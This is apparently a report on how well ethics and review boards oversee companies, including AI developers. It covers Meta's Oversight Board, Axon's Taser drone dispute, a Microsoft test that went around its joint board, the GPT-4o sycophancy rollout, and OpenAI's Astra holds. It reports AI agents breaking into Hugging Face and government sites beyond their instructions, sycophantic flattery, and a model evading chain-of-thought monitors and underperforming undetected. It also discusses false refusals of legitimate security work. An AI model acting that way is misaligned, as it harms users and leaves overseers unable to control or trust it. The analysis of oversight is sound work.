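The auditor has to write the last column before the test begins, preferably with experts who have not seen the board's decisions. Otherwise, almost any comment could count as catching a planted flaw, even Coast's request for a simpler consent form.

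The auditor can also assign time limits at random, giving one panel 72 hours and another 30 days to review the same application. The drug studies could not do this, so they could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the difficulty of the case. Because both panels review the same application, any consistent difference in the catch rate comes from the time limit. Delaying a planted change harms nobody because no real product is involved.

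If a board uses a language model to screen applications, the auditor also needs to compare panels that see the model's verdict with panels that do not, and to make sure that some of the verdicts are wrong. Suppose members catch 70% of faults unaided, 95% when the model flags the fault, and only 40% when it marks a faulty change as safe. If the model spots 80% of faults, members who use it catch 84%. If it spots half, they catch 67.5%. In this example, the model helps only if it spots more than about 55% of faults. A company could not find this threshold by measuring only the model's accuracy, because it depends on how readily members defer to the model. If members record their own view before they see the verdict, the auditor can also count how often they change a correct answer to a wrong one.

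### How many planted changes, and at what cost

A useful test needs more cases than most boards can take on. Suppose a board catches 90% of faulty applications when it has 30 days and 50% when it has 72 hours. The auditor needs about 20 faulty applications under each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. If the rates are 80% and 60%, the auditor needs about 80 under each limit.

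Planted applications also delay real ones. In the queue model, a board that receives nine applications a week takes seven days on average to decide. Adding one planted application every two weeks would double that to 14 days. Half of the planted applications are harmless twins, which leaves 13 faulty ones a year. At that rate, the test would take about three years to detect the large difference and more than 12 years to detect the small one, and real repairs would wait an extra week on average during that time.

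The company should therefore pay members for extra hours during the test. Companies whose boards work in similar ways could also pool their results, although differences between the boards would make the combined figure harder to interpret. The auditor should not plant applications in the emergency lane while a real emergency is open. The auditor can then test the 72-hour limit only in quiet periods, when members are less tired than in a crisis, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

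Deceiving board members has drawbacks. Members should agree beforehand that the company may plant applications, without learning when. The auditor should tell them soon after each decision that the application was planted, so that they don't spend days following up a product that does not exist. If the company uses the scores to dismiss individual members, the rest will protect themselves by refusing anything unusual. Publishing only the group's result makes this less likely. Members may also begin to suspect honest teams, so the company should ask the teams whether this has happened.

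GAO handled one side effect of its test well. When a real company sent plans to the ethics committee GAO had invented, GAO told the company it could not help and destroyed the documents. A planted AI application may similarly draw in teams that are not part of the test. For example, a security engineer may get an anxious call about an approval that never took place. The auditor should give a senior person in each of these teams a way to confirm that a case is a test.

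A company that writes its own test also has a reason to make it easy. It could plant applications with missing attachments, report that the board caught 95% of them, and never test whether the board notices harm to people outside the company. An outside auditor should choose the faults, and the company should commit to publishing the results before the test begins.

Planted applications cannot test a board's judgment on some of the most important questions, because those questions have no agreed answer. Reasonable people may disagree about whether a companion app should encourage lonely users to talk to it every night, so a refusal cannot be marked right or wrong. In such cases, the auditor can only send the same application to two panels and compare their reasons. Planted applications also cannot show whether the company would obey a refusal, since it loses nothing by stopping a product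 that does not exist.

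## Cases of boards outside the developer

Only real disputes can show whether a company obeys its board. Most of the evidence comes from boards outside the company, because many of them publish their decisions and their members can complain in public.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board chose its first cases in October 2020 and currently has 20 members (Oversight Board, 2026). Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, according to board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*.

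Meta's Oversight Board issues about three decisions a month. Users sent it more than 250,000 appeals in a single quarter, IT World Canada reported, so nearly all of them get no ruling. The board's influence therefore depends mainly on whether Meta changes its rules for everyone else's posts, which the board can only recommend.

The Oversight Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump. Facebook stopped him from posting on 7 January 2021, the day after the attack on the US Capitol. The board ruled on 5 May, 118 days later. It agreed that he had broken the rules by praising the rioters, but found that an "indefinite" suspension was also against the rules and told Facebook to reconsider the penalty. Facebook then set the suspension at two years.

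The Oversight Board sent the question of how long to suspend former president Donald Trump back to Meta, so the company made the decision. In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024), Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek credits the board with real independence and useful reforms, but argues that it too often avoids giving a definitive answer in the hardest cases. The referral did at least force Meta to set a length for the suspension and defend it.

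### What "75% adopted" means

Yoshino and Lemos write that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of its Oversight Board's recommendations in whole or in part, by the board's own count. Other accounts differ on whether Meta has carried out these recommendations or only agreed to changes, which a company can take years to make. Mr Branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025) says that Meta has implemented 75%. *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* says that Meta has agreed to make at least some changes in response to 75%.

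Meta (2022) reported that it had committed to implementing 75% of the board's 130 recommendations so far, or was exploring whether it could. The board counted only 27% as fully or partly implemented, apparently for the same quarter. Some of the gap was probably due to work in progress, since the board's figure had been 21% a quarter earlier.

Meta also publishes a table of its responses. In the 5 June 2026 edition, the latest 43 recommendations, which Meta answered over about a year, break down as follows.

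| Meta's response | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Implementing in full | 6 |
| Implementing in part | 13 |
| Assessing feasibility | 18 |
| Work Meta already does | 5 |
| No further action | 1 |

Meta's adoption rate for these recommendations is 44% if only the first two rows count, and 86% if "assessing feasibility" also counts, as it did in 2022. The rate is zero if a recommendation counts only once Meta has marked it complete. That last measure is too strict for recommendations this recent, but Meta had first answered 15 of the 18 in the feasibility row more than six months earlier.

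Meta can meet its 60-day deadline by answering that it is "assessing feasibility", without deciding anything. An AI company that copied this arrangement should also promise a date for its decision.

A percentage also counts every recommendation equally. Meta agreed in part to show warning labels on manipulated media in the user's own language, but it refused to write a separate standard for AI-generated content, which would have been a much larger change. In an earlier case, the board made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a programme that spares prominent users from automated moderation, and Meta chose to carry out 11 in full, according to Roth.

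The board itself grades Meta's work on its recommendations. Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* describes a scheme with seven categories, which separates changes that published information confirms from changes that Meta merely reports. A company's own board could sensibly use the same distinction. But the graders rely partly on Meta's internal data. Meta's *Tracking the Oversight Board's Impact* acknowledges that assessments of whether a change worked also come mainly from such data, though the board runs some checks of its own with research tools that Meta provides. Progress updates now appear twice a year instead of quarterly, which Meta attributes partly to limited resources.

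Douek's deeper complaint is that the board tracks whether Meta made a change, not whether anyone is better off. There has been at least one attempt to measure whether people benefited. After the board's decision on Iranian protest content, Instagram posts containing "marg bar Khamenei", a slogan that literally wishes death on Iran's leader, rose by 29%, according to Mr Branding. The rise suggests Meta was removing less political speech, but it could also mean that Iranians were protesting more. A comparison with slogans that Meta had always allowed would help distinguish the two explanations.

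### Changes that bypassed the board

The Oversight Board mostly reviews decisions Meta has already made. The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in January 2025, when Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and dropped some hate-speech rules that had protected immigrants and LGBTQ users. Meta also stopped looking for many kinds of rule-breaking posts and began relying on users to report them, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*.

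Meta did not consult its Oversight Board before announcing the end of fact-checking and other rule changes. The board objected that the changes were "announced hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. The board's binding power covers only posts, so it could not stop the new policy. It later used cases about individual posts to recommend that Meta study the harm the new rules might do to LGBTQ people and to users in poorer regions, and try to prevent it. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was assessing feasibility, and its table of responses still listed that answer a year later.

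Meta sometimes asks the board for advice in advance. When it was deciding where to introduce Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to misleading posts, the board advised holding the feature back in some circumstances until Meta could show it had dealt with the risks. Elsewhere the board suggested staggering the release until tests showed the safeguards were adequate. This is close to what an ethics board in an update pipeline would do. Meta said in June 2026 that it would follow the guidance in part.

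The board also recommended something very like a gate, asking Meta to make sure, whenever it introduces or significantly updates a type of content, that its moderators have the procedures and tools to deal with it. Meta classed this as work it already does. On the same day, it said it was assessing whether moderators could see every image in a multi-image post, even when only one had been sent for review. If Meta's existing process had worked well, moderators would presumably have had that ability from the start.

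Meta increasingly moderates content with an AI system that changes while in use. When the company proposed relying on more advanced models, the Oversight Board published a comment, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. It welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data, and it called for more testing, published results and independent oversight during the transition. Meta must restore a deleted post if the board orders it to, but it does not have to follow the board's advice about the model that deletes millions of posts.

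### What the board's members propose for AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies should set up bodies of a similar kind before a disaster forces them to. Such a body should have

- funding that the company cannot take back;
- members from around the world, with fixed and staggered terms, whom the company can remove only for cause;
- a defined remit that can adapt to new challenges, and a duty to act on it;
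- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public answer from the company to both;
- published decisions with reasons, judged against standards the company cannot rewrite when they become inconvenient.

Each of these removes a way for a company to punish or ignore its overseers. The Oversight Board's finances show that one of them, financial independence, is hard to achieve. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot reclaim what it has paid in. It added $150 million for three years in 2022, and a later "top-up" secures the board's work through 2028, according to the board's co-chair, Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*. But Meta is still the only contributor, as *Just Security* notes, and it can decline to pay next time. *Just Security* suggests that companies whose products impose costs on society could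 pay into a common fund instead.

The proposal is weaker on timing. Yoshino and Lemos want accountability before a catastrophe, but they model their board on one that mostly rules afterwards. Once a developer has made a model's weights public, it cannot recall the downloaded copies, whereas Meta can restore a post it wrongly deleted. An AI board of this kind would need the right to see a model before release, some control over which changes it reviews, and a deadline short enough for weekly updates. The list includes none of these, although a "duty to act" could be written to give the board some control over what it reviews.

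The Oversight Board's members also have a stake in adding a second company. *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* notes that this would strengthen the board's credibility and could bring in new money. Meta had so far declined to let the plan go forward, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

The Oversight Board has tried to gain influence over AI without a client. In July 2026 it published tests of ten AI models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The models were more likely to tell users not to protest when a government restricted speech, and they often cited local laws even though the testers were in Australia. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reported that no AI company had publicly shown interest in working with the board by then, and that the board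 had no formal way to make any of them respond. On 1 October the board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon makes Tasers and most of the body cameras that American police wear. Its AI ethics board had 12 members, among them academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. The board could only advise. But its chair, Barry Friedman, said that under its operating principles Axon was supposed to consult the board before announcing a product like an armed drone.

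This arrangement worked fairly well for several years. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting Axon to withdraw a tool that collected social media data. Axon also supported laws on licence-plate readers at the board's urging. These are the members' own claims, but Axon did hold back facial recognition in 2019 after the board advised against it.

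The board then spent more than a year on Project ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. Axon wanted to run a small pilot, using the weapon only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. It accepted that the weapon might save lives, but most members feared that police would use it too often and mainly against minorities, and that some departments would not enforce their own rules. Because Axon was free to go ahead anyway, the board also drew up safeguards, such as a ban on drones that fire autonomously.

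On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon announced that it had begun developing Taser drones for schools and other public places, as part of a plan to stop mass shootings in under 60 seconds. The board had just voted against a much narrower use and had never evaluated this one. Its members had begged the company not to announce it. Axon presented the announcement as the start of a public debate. Friedman called that "jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

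Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. (Schuett and colleagues give the total as 11, but the members' summary and Fortune (2022) say 12.) Axon paused the project. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, said it was unfortunate that the members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

Axon had no Taser-armed drone to release when it announced the project. *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (The Markup, 2023) reports that more than a year later, the company said it was still in the early stages and had no such product for sale. Axon could have argued that school shootings were an emergency and that a board which takes a year is too slow, but waiting a month for the board's opinion would have delayed only the announcement, not any rescue. A duty reviewer of the kind described earlier would have refused to treat the announcement as urgent.

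The pause did not end the project. In April 2023 Axon said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. That September the company described the Taser drone as part of its research and development. Axon's late 2026 press release about a sale to police in Howard County, Maryland, lists camera drones and Tasers for officers to carry. So the armed drone has been much delayed, but it is unclear how much of the delay is due to the board and how much to the difficulty of building the drone.

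### The successor council and the return of facial recognition

In September 2022 Axon set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Unlike the old board, it was led by an Axon executive vice president. A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles. The old board's reports were also no longer on the company's website. Axon has since published a report on the council's work in 2023 and a broader one for 2024 that also covers the company's own community team.

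In December 2025 the company began testing facial recognition on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada, which ended the old board's best-known success after six years. About 50 officers wore cameras that compared passers-by with watch lists of around 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. The officers did not learn of matches during their shifts, and staff analysed the results later.

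The old board had objected partly because it considered the technology unreliable, so it was reasonable to reconsider facial recognition once the technology improved. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) says that accuracy has risen significantly and that Axon is proceeding "with insights from" the new council, but he does not say what the council advised. Friedman wants Axon to publish the evaluations behind the accuracy claim. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the council examined the evidence and changed the old board's answer or never had the power to say no.

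The Edmonton test also shows that a public reviewer can be brought in too late. Police in Alberta must send the province's privacy commissioner an assessment of projects that collect highly sensitive personal data. The commissioner's office received the Edmonton assessment on 2 December, the day that police and Axon announced the pilot, which was due to finish by the end of the month. Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment* quotes a newspaper report in which the office said its review might not be complete before the pilot ended. The police replied that they did not legally need the commissioner's feedback for a trial, but the commissioner disagreed.

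If trials do not have to wait for a decision, an organisation can avoid a month-long review by running a series of three- or four-week trials. According to an essay quoted by Biometric Update, anyone who walks past one of these officers may be scanned without knowing it. That harm is the same whether the organisation calls the deployment a pilot or a full launch. Limited trials are still the best way to get evidence, so small trials should get a faster review but start only after the decision.

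### Google's council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted a week in 2019 and ended before any dispute over a product arose. According to Schuett and colleagues, it met resistance over some of the people Google had chosen. A company could consult employees and outside groups about proposed members before announcing them, but if nobody objects to a board, it may also be that nobody expects it to disagree with the company.

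### Resignation and publicity as sanctions

An advisory board has no legal means of enforcing its advice, but its members can object publicly or resign. At Axon they did both, and the public objections probably had more effect. They were in the news within a day of the announcement, and Axon was already withdrawing the plan for schools when the nine resigned, according to Al-Sibai in *Most of Company's Ethics Board Resigns in Disgust Over Taser-Wielding Drones*. The company may have acted because it knew they were about to resign, but it may also have acted because nearly everyone disliked the idea of armed drones in schools.

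After resigning, the members could no longer see what Axon was planning and lost what their statement calls an "unparalleled view" of products that police technology companies were only considering. Axon then replaced them with a council that it finds easier to work with. Resigning works only once, although the threat of it may restrain a company for years.

Members of the Oversight Board have faced the same choice and stayed. Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020) records that in July 2020, before the board had heard a case, a coalition asked the board's American members to resign unless Meta gave them the power to act quickly on voter suppression and climate denial. After the changes of January 2025, another coalition urged the whole board to resign, saying that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight", according to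 Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest*. By staying, the members kept their binding power over posts and the chance to influence Community Notes, but Meta has not acted on their advice about the January changes. It is unclear whether a mass resignation would have achieved more, but Axon's example gives little reason to expect more than a pause.

Both sanctions suit dramatic cases. A journalist can explain a Taser drone in a headline, but few readers would follow a story about a new threshold for a chatbot's safety filter. Most of the changes an AI board reviews are like the filter change, and a board that threatened to resign over each one would soon be ignored. A milder sanction would be the right to publish the board's advice on a fixed date, whatever the company decides. Axon's board was only beginning to write its public report when Smith made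 his announcement, and its reasons came out in January 2023, seven months after the resignations. If the 8–4 vote had been public in May, Axon would have had to explain in its announcement why it was overriding its own advisers.

### Do these boards mainly lend credibility?

Critics say that companies set up boards to look responsible. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine who left Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". Max Isaacs, a lawyer who worked with the board, objected to relying on companies to create their own overseers at all. Douek thinks the problem goes beyond hypocrisy. Within a few years, journalists, academics and even courts began to treat the Oversight Board as an authority, although it avoided many of the questions it was created to answer. A board that can earn respect by following procedures and publishing opinions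 has little reason to risk a fight with the company that funds it.

Axon's publicity illustrates the critics' point. The Howard County press release describes the council as independent and says it guides the design of the company's "products and services". But Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* says the council sees only "a limited number of early stage products per year". A police chief or town councillor who read only the press release could easily believe that the council had approved the drones in the contract.

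These boards have still had some effect. The company that dominates the American body camera market kept facial recognition off its cameras for six years. Meta has changed rules that campaigners had complained about for years without success, and Douek, one of the sharper critics of Meta's board, credits the board with some of those reforms. These gains came mostly where the company had not yet committed itself or had to give up little. Smith did not wait for advice before responding to the Uvalde shooting, nor did Mark Zuckerberg before changing Meta's approach to moderation.

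A company could answer much of the charge of rubber-stamping by publishing three figures alongside any claim about its board: how many of the year's changes the board saw, how many it advised against, and how many of those the company released anyway. Axon's figures for 2022 would have included a product that its board rejected and a broader version that the board never saw.

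## Cases of review bodies inside AI developers

Companies seldom publish their internal reviewers' decisions. Outsiders learn of them mainly from leaks, or from what a company chooses to explain after something goes wrong, so the known cases are probably not typical. Most of these reviewers are staff teams or committees of directors, and few are ethics boards in the strict sense. But they review the same kinds of change as ethics boards do, under the same commercial pressure, and some can delay a release, which few ethics boards can.

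### A test that went around the joint board

Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products, including the search engine Bing. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says they agreed on capability levels that trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. It says they have used this process for several models, including GPT-4.

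In 2022 Microsoft reportedly tested a version of Bing that ran on the then-unreleased GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper relaying an investigation by the *New Yorker*. Microsoft first told the *New York Times* that the test had not involved GPT-4, but after the *New Yorker* article came out, the company confirmed that it had. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations surrounding the episode, according to Windows Central.

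Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 can still be true, because the board may have reviewed it after the Indian test and before the public release. If so, the test resembles Edmonton's facial recognition trial, which also began before the official review was complete.

OpenAI's directors also seem to have learned of the test by accident. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. How much Altman knew is unclear, because Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft had not told OpenAI's leadership at the time. The researcher Jacob Hilton described the breach as "kind of completely ignored".

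The joint board could refuse approval, but apparently nothing in Microsoft's systems stopped a team from deploying a model without asking for it. A company can prevent this by making its servers reject any model without a recorded approval, for public tests as well as full releases. A joint board also needs to decide in advance what happens after a breach, because the bypassed partner may depend on the other for money and computing power.

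### A release that testers had doubts about

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people.

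The company had reviewed the update before releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks in unusual detail.

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on prepared questions | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly whether the model would help a malicious user, and how it answered questions on subjects such as suicide | OpenAI mentions no failure |
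| A/B test, which gives a few users the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model's behaviour seemed right | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the model's sycophancy because it measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used, in part, to train the new version. A model trained to please users will tend to score well on those ratings. OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but it did not yet test for sycophancy before a release.

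OpenAI also thinks that several changes combined to cause the problem. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal (the score that training pushes a model to raise), which had kept sycophancy in check. A board that approved the changes one at a time would also have had difficulty seeing the problem.

OpenAI then gave good metrics more weight than the unease of some testers, and later called this the wrong decision. Its account uses "we" throughout and does not identify who made the decision.

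OpenAI's testers are easy to overrate in hindsight. None of them had explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. Suppose five of every 100 updates are faulty, and testers feel uneasy about four of those and 19 of the 95 sound ones. If every doubt counted as a refusal, OpenAI would block 19 sound updates to stop four faulty ones. A less disruptive rule would give testers a few days to work out what bothers them and turn it into a test. That might have been enough in this case, because sycophancy is fairly easy to test for once somebody has named it.

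After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It had previously used tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also committed to acting on testers' impressions even when A/B test results look good, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It did not say who can block a launch on these grounds. If that person is also responsible for meeting the launch date, the promise may make little difference.

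The update would also have been hard to classify under a threshold based on size. OpenAI had expected it to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. It followed a series of similar updates to the model's personality, so a plan that exempted routine retraining might well have exempted it.

### Software that reviews product changes at Meta

For years, teams at Meta could not release a new feature to billions of users until staff reviewers had assessed its risks. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported from internal documents that software would soon handle up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill out a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met those requirements. Staff would no longer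 review projects by default, but would still review some, such as those with new risks.

The documents showed Meta considering automation even for AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled new and complex ones, and that it audits the automated decisions.

Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, rejected the report more firmly. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said staff write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and software applies them. A person takes over if the software flags a problem or no rule covers the case. He confirmed that the process includes a questionnaire and an instant decision.

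The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If people write a rule and software applies it, Meta is doing roughly what a board does when it approves a change plan in advance. The difficult part is detecting projects that do not fit the rules, and the software relies on the product team's answers to do this. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not judge them mainly on privacy. Meta judges product teams on how quickly they launch products. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

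Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, saw more merit in the plan. She thought automated flags could save reviewers from doing the same work twice, as long as people checked the system. Without automation, reviewers with too many applications may skim them all.

Legal requirements seem to have limited how far Meta could go. An agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, requires Meta to review products for privacy. Under the plan, Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control over product and data decisions for the European Union, where rules for online platforms are stricter.

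EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites an earlier report in *The Information* that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority to delay products. That change would matter more than the automation, because the teams could then only advise, however careful the human or automated reviews were.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation because technology could now handle routine work, according to Shibu (2025) in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. Meta gave no number, but Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put it at more than 100 people. In March 2026 Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, Protti (2026), wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI now does a first pass in most cases, while experts check its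 work and concentrate on new and serious problems. The software fills in forms, scans product proposals for possible problems and suggests safeguards, which goes further than applying the fixed rules that Sherman described.

Protti says the results are "dramatically better" but gives no error rate. Meta, which conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, could estimate one from its audits. If software decided 27,000 of 30,000 reviews and missed a serious risk in 1% of those decisions, it would miss 270 risks. Auditors who rechecked a random 5% of the software's decisions should find about 14 of them, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. The other 256 would remain, so Meta would also have to correct whatever rule or question caused the misses. The auditors also have to examine the product itself, because if they read only the questionnaire, they will repeat any mistake that began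 with a misleading answer.

### How OpenAI held back Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume. Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing, had not taken part in the attack.

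On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

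OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company meant to release. At the time, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other projects were waiting for safer computing environments. Smaller experiments continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

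OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 20 recently disclosed flaws, which it was less likely to have seen in training, and it found two unknown flaws during the test. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, with its production safeguards off, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

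OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The people affected by these false refusals are often trying to protect others.

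The release also involved a trade-off that tests alone could not settle. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra respected security limits better than Sol but was harder to monitor. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. In tests where staff told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection. To release Astra, somebody had to decide that its better behaviour in tests outweighed the weaker monitoring. An ethics board could usefully have considered that question.

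Later in September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation, and it paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it announced that it would hold back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had voiced concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour.

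### Who made these decisions

On paper, the Safety Advisory Group advises executives, who make the decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI did not mention either body in its four posts about Astra, published from 7 August to 3 September, so the posts do not confirm that each decision about the model followed this process.

| Decision | What is documented | What remains an assumption |
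|---|---|---|
| Pause on Astra work below the new security rules | OpenAI acted on internal tests and expert assessments | The advisory group recommended it and executives approved |
| Two-week training pause | OpenAI gave its reasons | The committee asked for it, or knew beforehand |
| Release with limited access | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient | The advisory group agreed and the committee examined the judgement |
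| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers raised concerns, and the head of safety systems explained the decision | She or her team made the decision |

OpenAI staff have one clearly documented power to stop work. If the company's monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule suits emergencies well because it requires no meeting and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But it covers research activity, and OpenAI has not described a similar power for staff over releases.

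OpenAI's safety committee has become more independent since its creation. When OpenAI (2024) set it up, Sam Altman was one of its four leaders and it could only make recommendations to the full board of directors. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* that he left that September and the committee gained powers. In November 2025 its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to say whether it had ever halted a release.

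In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the committee, which Kolter still chairs. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He still advises the government, and in that role he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He should be much harder to mislead than a director without technical training. The announcement does not mention any release that the committee has reviewed, delayed or stopped.

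Kolter may have good reasons not to discuss individual cases, since a company will not confide in directors who repeat what they are told. But the committee could publish how many releases it reviewed and how many it delayed each year, without naming the models or giving its reasons. Outsiders would then at least know whether it uses its power to delay releases, although a count of zero delays would be as ambiguous as a high approval rate.

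### What might explain each hold

Nobody has documented committee pressure in any of these decisions, though it could explain any of them. Other explanations have more support, and the strongest one differs from case to case.

The restrictions of 7 August are the easiest to explain. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the slowdown followed from the Preparedness Framework's rule for models at the Critical level. Once executives had the test results, they could not ignore that rule without openly breaking a public commitment. The law may also have influenced them, because OpenAI presents its safety practices as consistent with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily, according to an official there.

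The rule left room for judgement about whether Astra had reached the level. OpenAI was cautious and acted when it could not rule this out, more than three weeks before it was sure. The Hugging Face attack had probably made the company more cautious than it would have been in June.

The attack explains more of the two-week training pause, for which OpenAI said it needed an approach beyond the existing framework. It is hard to tell how much OpenAI wanted to prevent another attack and how much it wanted to avoid bad publicity, because the Hugging Face incident gave it both reasons at once. OpenAI says that the new security work caused "great cost and delays", and that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. These are OpenAI's own figures, but the expense is some evidence that the concern was real, because a company that only wanted better headlines could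 have spent less.

Commercial interest explains the limited release in September less well. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so restricting those functions had a cost. But OpenAI could sell the rest of Astra in the meantime, and it would have lost far more if attackers had used Astra to hack customers than it would from a slow start in one market.

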